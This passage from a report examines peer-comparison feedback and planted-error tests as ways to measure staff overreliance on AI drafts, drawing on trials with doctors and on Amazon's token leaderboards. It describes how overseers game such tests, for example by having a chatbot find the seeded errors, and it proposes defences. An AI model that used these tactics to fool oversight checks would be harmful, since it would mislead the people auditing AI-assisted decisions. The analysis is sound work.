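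Evidence from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is harder to interpret. Percival and colleagues cite a VA study by Madaras-Kelly and colleagues as another that found diagnosis shifting. But AJMC's *Tackling Antibiotic Prescribers Behaviors for Respiratory Infections at the VA* summarises an earlier conference report by Madaras-Kelly's team, which found that sinusitis became a smaller share of respiratory visits after feedback began. Gaming should have increased that share, because a sinusitis diagnosis can justify an antibiotic.

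Diagnoses can also change for reasons unrelated to feedback. At the Pennsylvania practices that Harrigan and colleagues followed, doctors recorded strep throat, which calls for an antibiotic, 15 times before the feedback, once during it and 591 times afterwards. The researchers consider gaming unlikely because the jump came after the feedback had stopped. If it had come during the feedback, an analyst would probably have suspected gaming.

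### Rankings of staff by AI use

Comparison can also push people to use AI more. In 2026, workers at Amazon and Meta could see rankings of who used the most tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. Amazon had set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Employees told the *Financial Times* that some colleagues were running AI agents on pointless tasks to increase their totals.

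Roytburg (2026) reports in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* that several Amazon employees worried that managers were watching their token use, even though the company had told staff it would not affect performance reviews. Roytburg also describes a ranking built by a Meta employee that covered roughly 85,000 workers and recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. It came down after a press report.

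Amazon closed one of its leaderboards, the employee-made Kirorank, in May. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff it had been created with "good intentions" but had raised costs because people inflated their AI use. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that by July, companies were finding that their AI bills had grown without a similar rise in productivity.

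The accounts of inflated use at Amazon rest largely on the *Financial Times*'s reporting, and nobody has published a count of how many employees took part, but the company has since publicly criticised the measure. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an October memo to engineers in which the author calls token counts a "deeply flawed" measure of productivity. The author doesn't abandon them, believing they still correlate with useful output, and encourages managers to compare their heaviest and lightest AI users to learn why some people use AI so little and whether the heaviest users are producing more.

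Token counts measure how much people use AI, and someone can use it heavily while checking everything it produces, so the rankings are evidence of gaming but not of overreliance. But an insurer that ranked its handlers by AI use while sending them reports on overreliance would give them contradictory instructions. A handler could raise their ranking by approving more drafts and improve their overreliance report by rejecting some at random.

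### Defences and what they cost

The most useful defence against rejecting outputs for show is to score under-reliance as well as overreliance. Suppose A has to keep her under-reliance rate at or below the typical peer's 5%. She can then reject only 15 more correct drafts, and if she picks drafts at random, she will catch about half an extra error on average. Her overreliance rate would fall from 60% to about 58%, which is hardly worth the effort. However, someone has to check which rejected drafts were correct, and a specialist who gets this wrong could count a good rejection against her.

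A specialist can do this by rechecking a random sample of rejections, but counting how many of the rejected drafts were right won't expose A. After a month of random rejections, about 23 of her 32 rejected drafts were right, compared with 20 of 32 for her typical peer. The specialist should also look at why she rejected them. A careful handler can usually point to something that looked wrong, such as a date that didn't match the invoice, whereas A would have to invent a reason. But writing reasons takes time, and A could ask a chatbot to invent hers. If a specialist needs ten minutes per draft, rechecking ten rejections for each of thirty handlers will take 50 hours a month.

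A's own history is more revealing. Only 4 of the 12 drafts she rejected the month before were correct. A jump from 4 correct drafts rejected to 23, just after she received a report about her acceptance rate, should prompt a conversation.

The insurer can stop handlers from choosing easy cases by assigning claims at random and recording every transfer, but then it can't send difficult claims to the people who are best at them. As a compromise, it can let experts take difficult claims but compare handlers only on claims that the software assigned at random.

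Keeping some tests unannounced makes it harder for handlers to check carefully only when they are being tested. The insurer can tell everyone that it plants errors without saying when or in which drafts. Telling a handler immediately that she missed a planted error probably helps her learn, but it also lets her warn colleagues who haven't seen that draft yet. Giving each handler a different version of the same kind of error would make warnings less useful, but the versions may not be equally difficult, which would make the comparison less fair.

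The organisation can also keep the figure out of decisions on pay and promotion, so overseers have less to gain from gaming it. Amazon's experience suggests that promising this is not enough if people fear that managers are looking at the figures anyway. It would be more convincing to hide individual figures from managers until a specialist has confirmed a problem. But overseers would then be less concerned about their reputations, and that concern may have made individual figures work in Clegg's trial. The organisation would also find it harder to act against someone who really is careless.

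Finally, the organisation can watch a broader figure that is harder to manipulate. *Implementing with intention* recommends this for antibiotics. Its measure, AXR, pools all respiratory diagnoses, so a doctor gains little by switching from one diagnosis to another. The disadvantage is that a pooled figure includes prescriptions that patients needed. For AI oversight, the equivalent would be the share of all final decisions that are wrong, which a specialist could estimate for the whole team from a random sample. If individual overreliance rates improve for six months but the team's final decisions don't, the handlers may be gaming the figures, or the planted errors may be a poor guide to the real ones.

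### Gaming that remains possible

Even with all these defences, a handler could paste every draft into a chatbot and ask it to find the mistakes. If the insurer made its seeded errors by altering drafts that the AI had got right, the same AI would probably find many of them, and the handler would look excellent without reading anything. The AI would be less likely to find its own real errors. The insurer could make this harder by using real errors from earlier drafts as some of its tests and comparing the handler's results on real and invented errors.

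Handlers can also learn what the tests look like. If the insurer's planted errors are always wrong figures or missing policy terms, handlers will learn to check for those and may pay less attention to everything else. Some of this is a real improvement, because the AI makes those mistakes too. Only a second review of ordinary drafts would show whether handlers had started missing other kinds of error.

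Managers may have as much reason to game the figures as the people they measure. Goodhart points out that authorities who set a target often want to show that it has been met, and may overlook manipulation to do so. A manager who has told a regulator that overreliance is falling could plant easier errors, drop disputed cases or ask few questions about a sudden improvement. To make this harder, the organisation could have a team outside the manager's department choose the errors and test their difficulty on people from outside that department. The team would also need to reuse some errors unchanged each quarter without letting the handlers recognise them.

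## Chilling effects on sound reliance, candour and morale

Peer comparison can do harm even if nobody games it. An overseer who fears being flagged may reject drafts she would rightly have approved, or stop admitting that she is unsure about a case. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up legitimate conduct because they fear it will count against them. The comparison may also make her unhappy in her job.

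Hunter and colleagues predict that reliance drills could make staff too sceptical of the AI, push them toward AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor, or make them anxious. Nobody appears to have tested these predictions in a workplace. The nearest evidence comes mainly from studies of doctors, and it is much better for some reactions than for others.

| Possible reaction | Evidence |
|---|---|
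| Rejecting good AI outputs | Measured in short experiments with AI, and in a similar form among doctors who received warning letters |
| Hiding doubts and mistakes | Suggested by before-and-after studies in radiology |
| Switching to unmonitored AI tools | Only predicted |
| Burning out or leaving | Trials with doctors measured job satisfaction and burnout, but not departures |

### Two trials that measured morale

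In *When peer comparison information harms physician well-being*, Reiff, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested peer comparison on 199 primary care physicians at UCLA Health, a hospital system in Los Angeles. Every physician received a monthly email with her completion rate, which was the share of recommended preventive care, such as screening tests, that her patients had completed in the previous three months. The researchers randomly divided the 42 clinics into three equal groups:

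- **Own figure only:** Physicians received no information about their colleagues' rates.
- **Peer comparison:** The emails also named the 25 physicians with the highest rates and told each recipient roughly where she stood.
- **Peer comparison with trained leaders:** Physicians received the same emails as the second group, and the leaders of their clinics attended two four-hour workshops on supporting them.

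The researchers planned a year-long trial but stopped it after five months because of COVID-19. They then compared the share of preventive care due that physicians had ordered within a week of a visit, and the physicians' answers to an April 2020 survey.

| | Own figure only | Peer comparison | Peer comparison with trained leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care ordered | 9.4% | 10.5% | 9.9% |
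| Job satisfaction (1 to 7) | 5.47 | 4.95 | 5.29 |
| Burnout (1 to 5) | 1.93 | 2.47 | 2.09 |
| Feeling supported by leaders (1 to 5) | 3.52 | 3.02 | 3.55 |

Reiff and colleagues found that peer comparison did not significantly increase the care physicians ordered. After adjusting for physicians' earlier answers and backgrounds, they estimated that it lowered job satisfaction by 0.55 points (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 1.01) and raised burnout by 0.33 points (0.03 to 0.63). Four months after the emails stopped, job satisfaction was still 0.60 points lower, but the difference in burnout was no longer statistically significant.

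Physicians in the first group also received their own figures, so the harm came from adding the comparison, not from measuring people. The researchers found no sign that the harm depended on how well a physician had been performing. The pandemic cannot easily explain it either, because all three groups lived through it and the results held after adjustment for the number of COVID-19 cases each physician saw. But April 2020 was an exceptionally hard month for doctors, and the same emails might have bothered them less in a normal year.

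Doctor, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician Job Satisfaction After Peer Comparison Feedback*, found no such harm. They used an exit survey from Meeker's antibiotic trial, in which emails told some clinicians whether they were among the best 10% at avoiding unnecessary prescriptions. Of the 248 clinicians, 201 rated their job satisfaction on a five-point scale. Those who had received the emails scored 0.11 points higher than those who hadn't (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.42).

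The researchers had decided in advance that a fall of 0.32 points in job satisfaction would be large enough to matter. That is roughly what would happen if a third of clinicians lowered their rating by one point. Their result rules out a fall that large but not a smaller one. They asked only one question about job satisfaction, and only once, after the emails had ended. If the unhappiest clinicians were less likely to answer, the survey would also have missed some of the harm.

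The two trials measured satisfaction on different scales, so I compare them in standard deviations. Peer comparison lowered satisfaction by about 0.45 standard deviations at UCLA (0.07 to 0.82) and raised it by about 0.13 in Meeker's trial (from 0.22 lower to 0.48 higher). A small fall of 0.1 or 0.2 would fit both results. But if the two schemes had the same effect, chance alone would not often produce estimates this far apart, so differences between the schemes or their settings probably mattered.

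### Why the UCLA emails may have hurt

Doctor and colleagues suggest that three features of the antibiotic emails protected clinicians:

| | UCLA | Meeker's antibiotic trial |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the figure | Partial, because patients had to complete the care | Full, because the clinician decides what to prescribe |
| Privacy | Everyone could see who was in the top 25 | Each clinician saw only her own result |
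| Places at the top | 25 | Unlimited, because everyone who tied with the best 10% counted |

This explanation is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned these features, and the trials differed in other ways. Meeker's clinicians had volunteered, while the UCLA physicians didn't know they were in a study. The antibiotic emails also worked, and people may resent a comparison less if they can see themselves improving.

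Harsh wording doesn't seem to explain the harm. Meeker's emails initially told most clinicians that they were "not a top performer", but the harm came from UCLA's emails, which told physicians in the middle of the range that they were "almost a High Performer".

The third UCLA group provides stronger evidence because the researchers chose its clinics at random. Its physicians saw the same public list with the same 25 places, and their scores depended just as much on their patients. Yet after adjustment, their job satisfaction was 0.45 points higher than that of physicians who received the same emails without trained leaders, so a public list doesn't have to damage morale.

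Reiff and colleagues think physicians took the emails as a sign that their leaders didn't support them. In a later survey, one physician called the comparison "inappropriate", and others objected to being judged by a single number. The workshops taught leaders to explain how preventive care helps patients and why UCLA measured it this way. However, no group had trained leaders without peer comparison, so the training may have raised morale on its own rather than made the emails less hurtful. The training also came with monthly check-ins and individual meetings, so the trial can't show which part helped.

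An insurer that compares its claims handlers could easily copy most of the protective features by keeping each figure private, counting everyone who meets the benchmark as a top performer, and having managers explain what the figure leaves out. Giving handlers control over the figure is harder. A handler can decide to check more carefully, but she doesn't choose her caseload and may be unable to catch some errors. In this respect, her overreliance rate is closer to UCLA's completion rate than to an antibiotic rate. The insurer could reduce the problem by counting only errors that a competent handler could catch in the time available. Keeping figures private may also make the feedback less effective, because concern for reputation may explain part of the improvement in Clegg's trial.

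Staff can help an employer spot feedback that would offend them before it does damage. About a year after the UCLA trial, Reiff and colleagues showed physicians a sample email and asked whether the department should resume such emails. Of the 150 who answered, 54% said no. Opposition was highest, at 68%, among those who had received the comparison but whose leaders had not been trained. The researchers recommend involving recipients in the design and asking what they infer from a message before sending it to everyone.

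### Electronic monitoring of staff

A peer-comparison scheme also requires the employer to record what overseers do. Research on electronic monitoring in other jobs suggests that this does a small amount of harm in itself. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined the results of 70 samples of workers. Monitored workers were slightly less satisfied (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly more stressed (0.11), and they performed no better (−0.01).

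A correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1% of the variation between people, so monitoring is far from the main reason some workers are stressed. Some of the studies were surveys, which can't establish that monitoring caused the difference. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) also found more stress and no gain in performance. In that review, workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

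This is a reason to collect only the data the scheme needs. The insurer can calculate an overreliance rate without recording a handler's screen or counting her keystrokes.

### Warning letters and good prescriptions

A frightened overseer may protect herself by approving fewer drafts, including fewer correct ones. Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older and disabled people, offers a comparable case. It sent warning letters to doctors, and researchers could check whether the recipients also stopped prescribing drugs that patients needed.

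Medicare's first letters to heavy prescribers had no detectable effect. Sacarny, Yokum and colleagues (2016), in *Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect*, studied 1,518 people who prescribed far more opioids, stimulants and similar drugs than others in their state and specialty. On average, their patients filled about five times as many of these prescriptions. In September 2014, Medicare officials wrote to a random half of the prescribers, using text and charts to show how much they differed from their peers. The letters did not explicitly threaten an audit or a penalty.

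Over the next 90 days, the average prescriber in the control group had 461 prescriptions filled. Sacarny and colleagues estimated that the letters raised this by 3.5 (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 13.4). They could therefore rule out a reduction of more than 1.4%. They found no effect after 180 days either.

The post office returned 131 of the 760 letters, and officials had to find new addresses. Many of the prescribers may also have been unlikely to respond to a polite comparison, since investigators had already looked into 21% of them for fraud or abuse. But the letters also had no detectable effect on the prescribers who had not been investigated.

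For the next trial, the team used better addresses and more recent data, wrote several times, and put more emphasis on the consequences of inappropriate prescribing. The drug was quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often prescribe for agitation in people with dementia, although it can cause weight gain, falls and other serious harm. The team selected the 5,055 primary care doctors who prescribed the most quetiapine and sent a random 2,527 of them three letters between April and October 2015. The letters said that their prescribing was high compared with their peers' and that Medicare was reviewing it. The other doctors received letters about an unrelated regulation.

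These letters worked. Harnisch, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes*, followed the doctors' patients with dementia until the end of 2018:

| Patients with dementia | Days of quetiapine per quarter, control group | Reduction due to the letters |
|---|---|---|
| In nursing homes | 10.3 | 0.7 days (6.7%) |
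| Living in the community | 9.9 | 1.5 days (14.8%) |

The reduction lasted throughout follow-up among patients in the community, but only for about the first year and a half among those in nursing homes. Harnisch and colleagues suggest that nursing-home patients may have had more severe symptoms, or that the homes as well as the doctors influenced prescribing.

The letters did not appear to harm patients. In nursing homes, 18.5% of patients in the letter group showed agitated behaviour in a given quarter, compared with 18.6% in the control group. Hospital stays were also similar, and doctors did not switch patients to other antipsychotics. Patients in the community were slightly less likely to die if their doctor had received the letters, but the researchers tested many outcomes, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

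Of the patients who take quetiapine, those with dementia are the least likely to be worse off without it. Harnisch and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to people with serious mental illnesses, who often benefit greatly from antipsychotics. The trial's first evaluation, published by Sacarny's team in 2018, did look at such patients. Over nine months, patients with an accepted reason for taking quetiapine received about 2% less of it, and those without one received about 6% less. The doctors were selective, but they also cut back on prescriptions that guidelines support. The evaluation found no increase in hospital visits or deaths.

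An overseer would need to be much more selective than this, because most of the drafts she accepts are right. Overseer A accepts 12 wrong drafts and 376 right ones a month. If a warning led her to accept 6% fewer wrong drafts and 2% fewer right ones, she would catch less than one more error a month and reject seven or eight more correct drafts. That would be worthwhile only if a missed error did about ten times as much harm as a needless rejection. Lu's experiments with second opinions found a similar trade-off.

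The two Medicare trials differed in several ways, including the drug, the doctors and the number of letters, so they don't establish that threats work while comparisons fail. Hallsworth's letters to English GPs also reduced prescribing without mentioning a review. Harnisch and colleagues think the stronger language may explain the large effect, but testing this would require sending both versions to similar doctors.

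Some organisations choose a milder benchmark to avoid this kind of overcorrection. *Testing feedback message framing and comparators to address prescribing of high-risk medications*, the plan for a trial in Ontario nursing homes, reports that the provincial quality agency considered comparing doctors with the best 10% of their peers. The agency worried that doctors would stop medicines patients needed rather than review each case carefully, so the researchers used the best 25%. For AI overseers, choosing the best peers on both error rates would address the same worry more directly.

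### Hiding doubts and mistakes

If a handler realises on Friday that she approved a bad claim on Monday, the insurer wants to know while it can still stop the payment. But if it adds every error it discovers to her record, it gives her a reason to keep quiet. Suppose handler A has accepted 12 of 20 known errors. Reporting another makes it 13 of 21, which raises her overreliance rate from 60% to 62%.

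Radiologists have faced this problem for years. Under traditional peer review, a radiologist rereads a colleague's old scan and scores her agreement with the original report. The American College of Radiology introduced a widely used version, RADPEER, in 2002. Larson, Broder and colleagues write in *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (2020) that after nearly 20 years, nobody had shown that scoring meaningfully improves radiologists' performance or measures it validly.

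Many radiology departments have replaced scoring with peer learning. Radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, including excellent catches and mistakes, and discuss them as a group. *Transitioning to Peer Learning* (Lee, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes how a hospital network in Philadelphia made the change. Radiologists there identified five significant discrepancies in 2018 under scored review, and submitted 416 cases in 2019 under peer learning.

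This comparison greatly exaggerates the gain in candour. Of the 416 cases, 146 were "great calls", in which a colleague had spotted something difficult. The other 270 included minor problems, whereas the five from 2018 were errors that a committee had judged significant. Under the old system, radiologists were also asked to review randomly chosen scans, while under the new one they were encouraged to submit a case whenever they noticed a discrepancy. That change would produce more cases even if nobody had been afraid of the scores.

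A second department saw a similar change, with submissions rising from 3 to 36 a month (Sharpe, Huffman and colleagues, 2018, *Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review*). Neither study had a control group, and both counted submitted cases rather than mistakes prevented from reaching patients. The studies suggest that professionals will discuss many more errors when the system is built for learning, but they don't show that scoring had kept people silent.

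In the Philadelphia survey, 17 of 22 radiologists agreed that peer learning gave them more opportunities to learn. But several worried that managers would use the new information to judge them. The old system had identified too few significant errors to be useful for that, while the new one identified enough to be threatening. The head of the department had to promise that nobody would calculate error rates from the submissions. Staff also removed names from the cases before presenting them.

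According to its *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation*, the ACR now lets facilities meet its quality requirements with peer learning instead of scored review, but they must have a written policy that keeps peer-learning material out of any individual's performance evaluation.

The disadvantage of peer learning is that it can't monitor individual performance if it replaces peer review (Haas, Mogel and Attaya, 2020). Somebody still has to notice a radiologist who is dangerously bad at the job. Donnelly recommends replacing scores with descriptions of what happened and keeping the learning programme separate from any monitoring for poor performance. Scored review hasn't disappeared. On its *RADPEER* page, the ACR announces a new product that combines peer review and peer learning in one programme.

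An organisation that oversees AI can separate the two more cleanly than a radiology department can, because it can plant errors. The insurer could calculate overreliance rates only from planted errors and random second reviews, leaving out any mistake that a handler reports herself, even if a random review later finds it. This would slightly understate her overreliance, but the insurer would learn about real errors in time to correct them.

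The same rule should cover doubts. A handler who asks a colleague to look at a draft is doing her job well, and the insurer shouldn't treat the request as weakness. It does need to record whether she asked for help with a planted error, because otherwise it could credit her with a catch her colleague made. It could count asking for help as a catch for the person who asked, as long as she says what bothers her about the draft. Without that condition, she could get credit for catches by passing every draft to someone else.

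### Moving to unmonitored tools

A doctor who dislikes having her use of the hospital's AI measured could instead paste a patient's message into a chatbot on her phone. No trial of peer comparison has measured how many people react this way. Peer-comparison trials on prescribing offer no guide, because a doctor can't easily write prescriptions outside the system that records them.

The switch would be worse than the overreliance it concealed. The hospital could no longer plant errors or learn what the chatbot had got wrong, and private information might end up with an outside company. The doctor's figures could even improve, because if she used the official AI only for easy messages, she would see fewer of its hard-to-spot errors.

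The hospital could look for a warning sign in records it already keeps. If a doctor used the official AI's drafts for 60% of her replies before the scheme and 20% afterwards, but answered as many messages in the same time, she might be getting help elsewhere. She might also have become faster at writing her own replies, or stopped trusting the AI's drafts. An anonymous survey would be a better way to find out than searching her phone, which would add to the feeling of surveillance that may have led her to avoid the official AI.

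Hunter and colleagues recommend a debriefing after each drill, which is sensible but untested. It won't help much if the official tool is worse than an outside chatbot, because some staff will use the chatbot to save time whether or not anyone measures their reliance on the official tool.

### When a dashboard punishes disagreement

An employer can also use figures on individual staff to make them follow an AI more closely. Ross and Herman (2023) described such a system at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, an investigation for the health news outlet STAT. The nH Predict algorithm estimated how long each patient would need in a rehabilitation facility. Case managers, who followed the patients' progress, could in principle disagree with its estimates.

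According to the investigation, managers set a target of keeping stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction and later tightened it to 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide to help plan patients' care and did not decide what the insurer covered.

For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to a case manager's average, she could let one patient stay longer only by sending another home early. Either way, she had little room to act on what she saw at the bedside.

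The investigation doesn't establish how often the algorithm was wrong. Families who sued UnitedHealth allege that patients won more than 90% of their appeals against denied care, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so their success rate can't be applied to everyone else.

The naviHealth target resembles an acceptance rate, with managers penalising low figures instead of high ones. Suppose the insurer in the earlier examples required handlers to accept at least 99% of drafts. Overseer B, the best of the three, reviews 400 drafts a month and rejects 12, all of them wrong. Under the new target she could reject only four, so she would have to approve eight errors she had caught. Her manager's dashboard would show an improvement even though her overreliance rate had risen from 40% to 80%.

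An employer can create this pressure without setting an explicit target. If a handler can accept a draft with a click but has to write a paragraph to reject one, software that ranks handlers by speed penalises her for disagreeing with the AI. An organisation that wants people to catch errors should check whether rejecting drafts worsens their results on any other measure it collects. It should also protect a handler who rejects a correct draft for a good reason, since she will sometimes misjudge a draft.

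### Legal limits on measuring overseers

The naviHealth target would fit badly with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard or override the output. An overseer who may lose her job for rejecting an output has that ability formally but not in practice. In the United States, Medicare officials told private insurers in February 2024 that they can't end a patient's rehabilitation coverage based on an algorithm's prediction alone. Neither rule directly bans a target for agreeing with the AI, but both make one hard to defend.

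In the European Union, employers that measure staff overreliance on AI have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires them to tell staff what they record and why, and to collect no more than they need. They often have to assess the risks before they begin systematic monitoring. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects on people, so an insurer shouldn't let its dashboard suspend a claims handler automatically.

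Seeded errors make full openness difficult, because a test doesn't measure much if staff know when to expect it. An employer can usually keep the timing secret as long as it tells staff about the programme, including what it records, who sees the results and what happens to people with poor figures.

The AI Act adds duties when the monitoring itself uses AI. It classifies AI systems that evaluate workers' performance as high-risk and requires employers to inform workers before using one. A spreadsheet that only calculates a rate, such as 12 out of 20, is unlikely to count, but an AI system that assesses which of a handler's decisions were wrong might. These duties, like those in Article 14, apply from 2 December 2027.

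National rules can be stricter. In Germany, an employer with a works council, which represents employees within a company, generally can't introduce such a scheme without the council's agreement, because the council has a say over any technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. New York State requires much less. Private employers there who monitor staff's email, phone or internet use must give new employees written notice.

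## Testing whether the scheme works

If overreliance falls after an organisation starts sending reports, the reports may not be the cause. Overseers flagged after a bad month would probably have improved anyway, and everyone's overreliance may already have been falling. A randomized trial solves both problems, but it often needs more overseers than an organisation has.

### Improvement without any feedback

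Overseer A accepted 12 of 20 wrong outputs (60%) in one month, but the earlier estimate of her true rate was about 49%. Her expected rate for the next month is also about 49%, even if nobody sends her a report, and she has nearly a three in four chance of accepting fewer than 12 of the next 20 wrong outputs. A manager who coached her between the two months would probably see an improvement and credit the coaching.

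This is regression to the mean. People chosen for an extreme result tend to have a less extreme one next time, because the luck behind the first result usually doesn't repeat. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, gives an example from a health plan's members with chronic heart or lung disease. The most expensive fifth cost an average of $20,000 to $27,000 each in one year, depending on the disease, and $7,000 to $10,000 the next. The plan had no programme for these diseases at the time. If it had bought one, the vendor could have claimed savings of thousands of dollars per patient. *Digital health tools and point solutions* (2026) warns that some vendors still calculate their savings this way.

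Doctors' prescribing rates show a similar pattern. Asrani, Parks and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the likelihood of hospitalists to repeatedly prescribe high rates of antibiotics*, followed 70 doctors at three Atlanta hospitals. They counted a doctor as a high prescriber if she used over 25% more of a type of antibiotic than expected from her patients' conditions. For broad-spectrum antibiotics, only about half of the high prescribers were still high in the next two-month period, without any intervention. Asrani and colleagues take this as evidence that high prescribing persists. That is reasonable, because only about a quarter of all doctors were high at any time. But a hospital that had sent every high prescriber a warning would still have seen about half of them drop out of the high group, even if the warnings had no effect.

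Using more data before flagging anyone reduces the problem. If A had accepted 36 of 60 wrong outputs over three months, also 60%, her expected rate for the next month would be about 54%. To remove the problem, the organisation can flag people first and then choose at random which of them receive a report. Both groups will regress by about the same amount, so any difference between them afterwards is due to the report or to chance. Medicare's trial of letters to heavy opioid prescribers used this design.

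### Improvement that had already begun

Regression to the mean affects people selected for extreme results, not the average of a whole workforce. An organisation could therefore send everyone a report and compare the overall average before and after. But that average may be changing for reasons unrelated to the reports, as it was at Emory Healthcare.

Witt and colleagues studied 169 hospitalists at Emory's five hospitals in 2023 and 2024. Each hospital's doctors had one teaching session and then received an email every two months with a personal report on their use of broad-spectrum antibiotics, adjusted for their patients' conditions. The hospitals began at different times between July 2023 and March 2024. *Impact of peer-comparison feedback on hospitalists’ antibiotic prescribing of broad-spectrum antibiotics* (Fridkin, Witt and colleagues, 2026) states that their order was random. This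 stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare hospitals that have started with hospitals that haven't during the rollout, which helps to separate the effect of the reports from a general trend.

The main analysis covered 145 doctors at four of the hospitals, because the fifth joined late. Prescribing was 8% lower with the reports than without them (a ratio of 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 0.96), but prescribing had already been falling before the first report went out. After the researchers adjusted for time and differences between patients, the ratio was 0.97 (0.91 to 1.04), so they could not show that the reports had any effect. Witt and colleagues point out that a simple before-and-after study would have found a significant reduction.

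Unread reports don't seem to explain the result. After the third report, the researchers asked the 145 doctors whether they had seen it. Of the 94 who replied, 76 confirmed that they had received and understood the reports. An analysis of those 76 alone gave similar results.

The Emory study had too few doctors to rule out a small benefit, such as a 3% reduction, which is close to what Hallsworth's letters achieved in England. Witt and colleagues think the reports would have worked better if specialists had also contacted the high prescribers, but they didn't test this. Setting up the scheme was expensive, and they advise against continuing it unchanged.

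AI overseers' figures can also change because the errors become easier or harder to catch. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten different fake scam emails to more than 19,500 staff of a Californian health system over eight months. The share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1% or 2% for the least convincing emails to more than 30% for the most convincing. Training reduced clicking by only about 2 percentage points. An employer that sent a convincing email before the training and a weak one afterwards would have greatly overestimated its benefit. The researchers avoided this mistake by sending the same emails to an untrained control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked.

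### Designing a trial for AI overseers

Suppose a large insurer wants to test peer comparison on its claims handlers. It could randomly divide them into three groups:

- **No feedback:** The insurer plants errors in their drafts but doesn't tell them how they did.
- **Own figures only:** Each handler receives her overreliance and under-reliance rates, with examples of errors she missed.
- **Own figures and peer comparison:** Each handler receives the same report plus the best peers' figures.

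The difference between the second and third groups shows what the peer comparison adds. The Alabama diabetes trial measured this difference, but it had no group without feedback, so it can't show whether seeing their own figures improved the care physicians gave.

All three groups should know that the insurer plants errors and records the results. Otherwise, the handlers who receive reports may improve simply because they know someone is watching. The software should stop every planted error before it affects a customer, without revealing anything to the group that gets no feedback.

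Randomizing individuals gives the most precise results and suits people who work separately. In a shared office, someone in the control group may read a colleague's feedback report. Randomizing whole teams makes this less likely but requires more people, because teammates share a manager and habits and so tend to behave alike. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* advises researchers to allow for this similarity even when they expect it to be slight.

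The insurer should judge the scheme on new planted errors, not ones it has already shown people in their reports. All three groups should get the same errors, and whoever plants them shouldn't know which handler is in which group. To stop colleagues warning each other, the insurer could use methods from the phishing study *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which randomly divided staff into 30 groups, varied the timing of its fake emails and never sent anyone the same one twice.

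The insurer should measure under-reliance as well as overreliance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's use of AI, recommends this. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measured both with five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. The insurer could similarly include some drafts that specialists have confirmed are correct.

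Whoever runs the test should decide in advance how much extra under-reliance to accept. If a handler sees 20 wrong drafts and 380 right ones a month, and her overreliance rate falls by 6.2 points, she catches about 1.2 more errors a month. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless rejection, about 12 more needless rejections a month would cancel the benefit, which is a rise of only about 3.3 points in her under-reliance rate.

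Final accuracy is harder to measure directly. If the AI errs on 5% of drafts and handlers accept 40% of those errors, errors get through in 2% of all drafts. Confirming a fall from 2% to 1.7% would require specialists to recheck about 30,000 ordinary drafts in each group, so the insurer will have to estimate final accuracy mainly from the two error rates. A smaller recheck is still worthwhile because it could show whether handlers have become much worse at catching real errors.

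The insurer should also record how long reviews take and survey handlers' morale before and during the trial. With 85 handlers in each group, the survey would probably detect a drop in job satisfaction as large as the one in UCLA's trial, but could easily miss a drop half that size.

The main analysis should count every handler in her assigned group, even if she never opens a report. Sacarny and colleagues did this in their study of Medicare letters, and included people whose letters the post office returned, because some letters will always go astray in a real scheme. The insurer should still record who opens the reports. In Ho and colleagues' study, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds.

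### Hunter's proposed experiment

Hunter and colleagues propose a simpler trial of reliance drills. About 150 medical students would have an hour to answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. One group would work without AI, another would receive AI advice, and a third would receive the same advice plus one or two unscored questions with planted errors. Students in the third group would learn immediately whether they had caught the errors.

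The group without AI would show whether the AI's advice made students miss questions they could have answered alone. The insurer's trial can't show this. A workplace could approximate such a group by hiding the AI's draft in a random sample of cases.

In the three-group version, only the drill group would see planted errors. If it did better, the errors alone might have made students more careful, even without feedback. Hunter and colleagues suggest an optional fourth group that sees the errors but gets no feedback, and that group seems well worth including.

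The experiment would be an inexpensive way to test whether immediate feedback changes behaviour at all. It wouldn't show whether any effect lasts beyond an hour or whether peer comparison helps.

### How many overseers a trial needs

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they hope. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula for trials that randomize groups. It also works here if we treat each overseer as a group of decisions:

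*Overseers per arm = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² × design effect ÷ errors per overseer*

*Design effect = 1 + (errors per overseer − 1) × share of variation due to differences between overseers*

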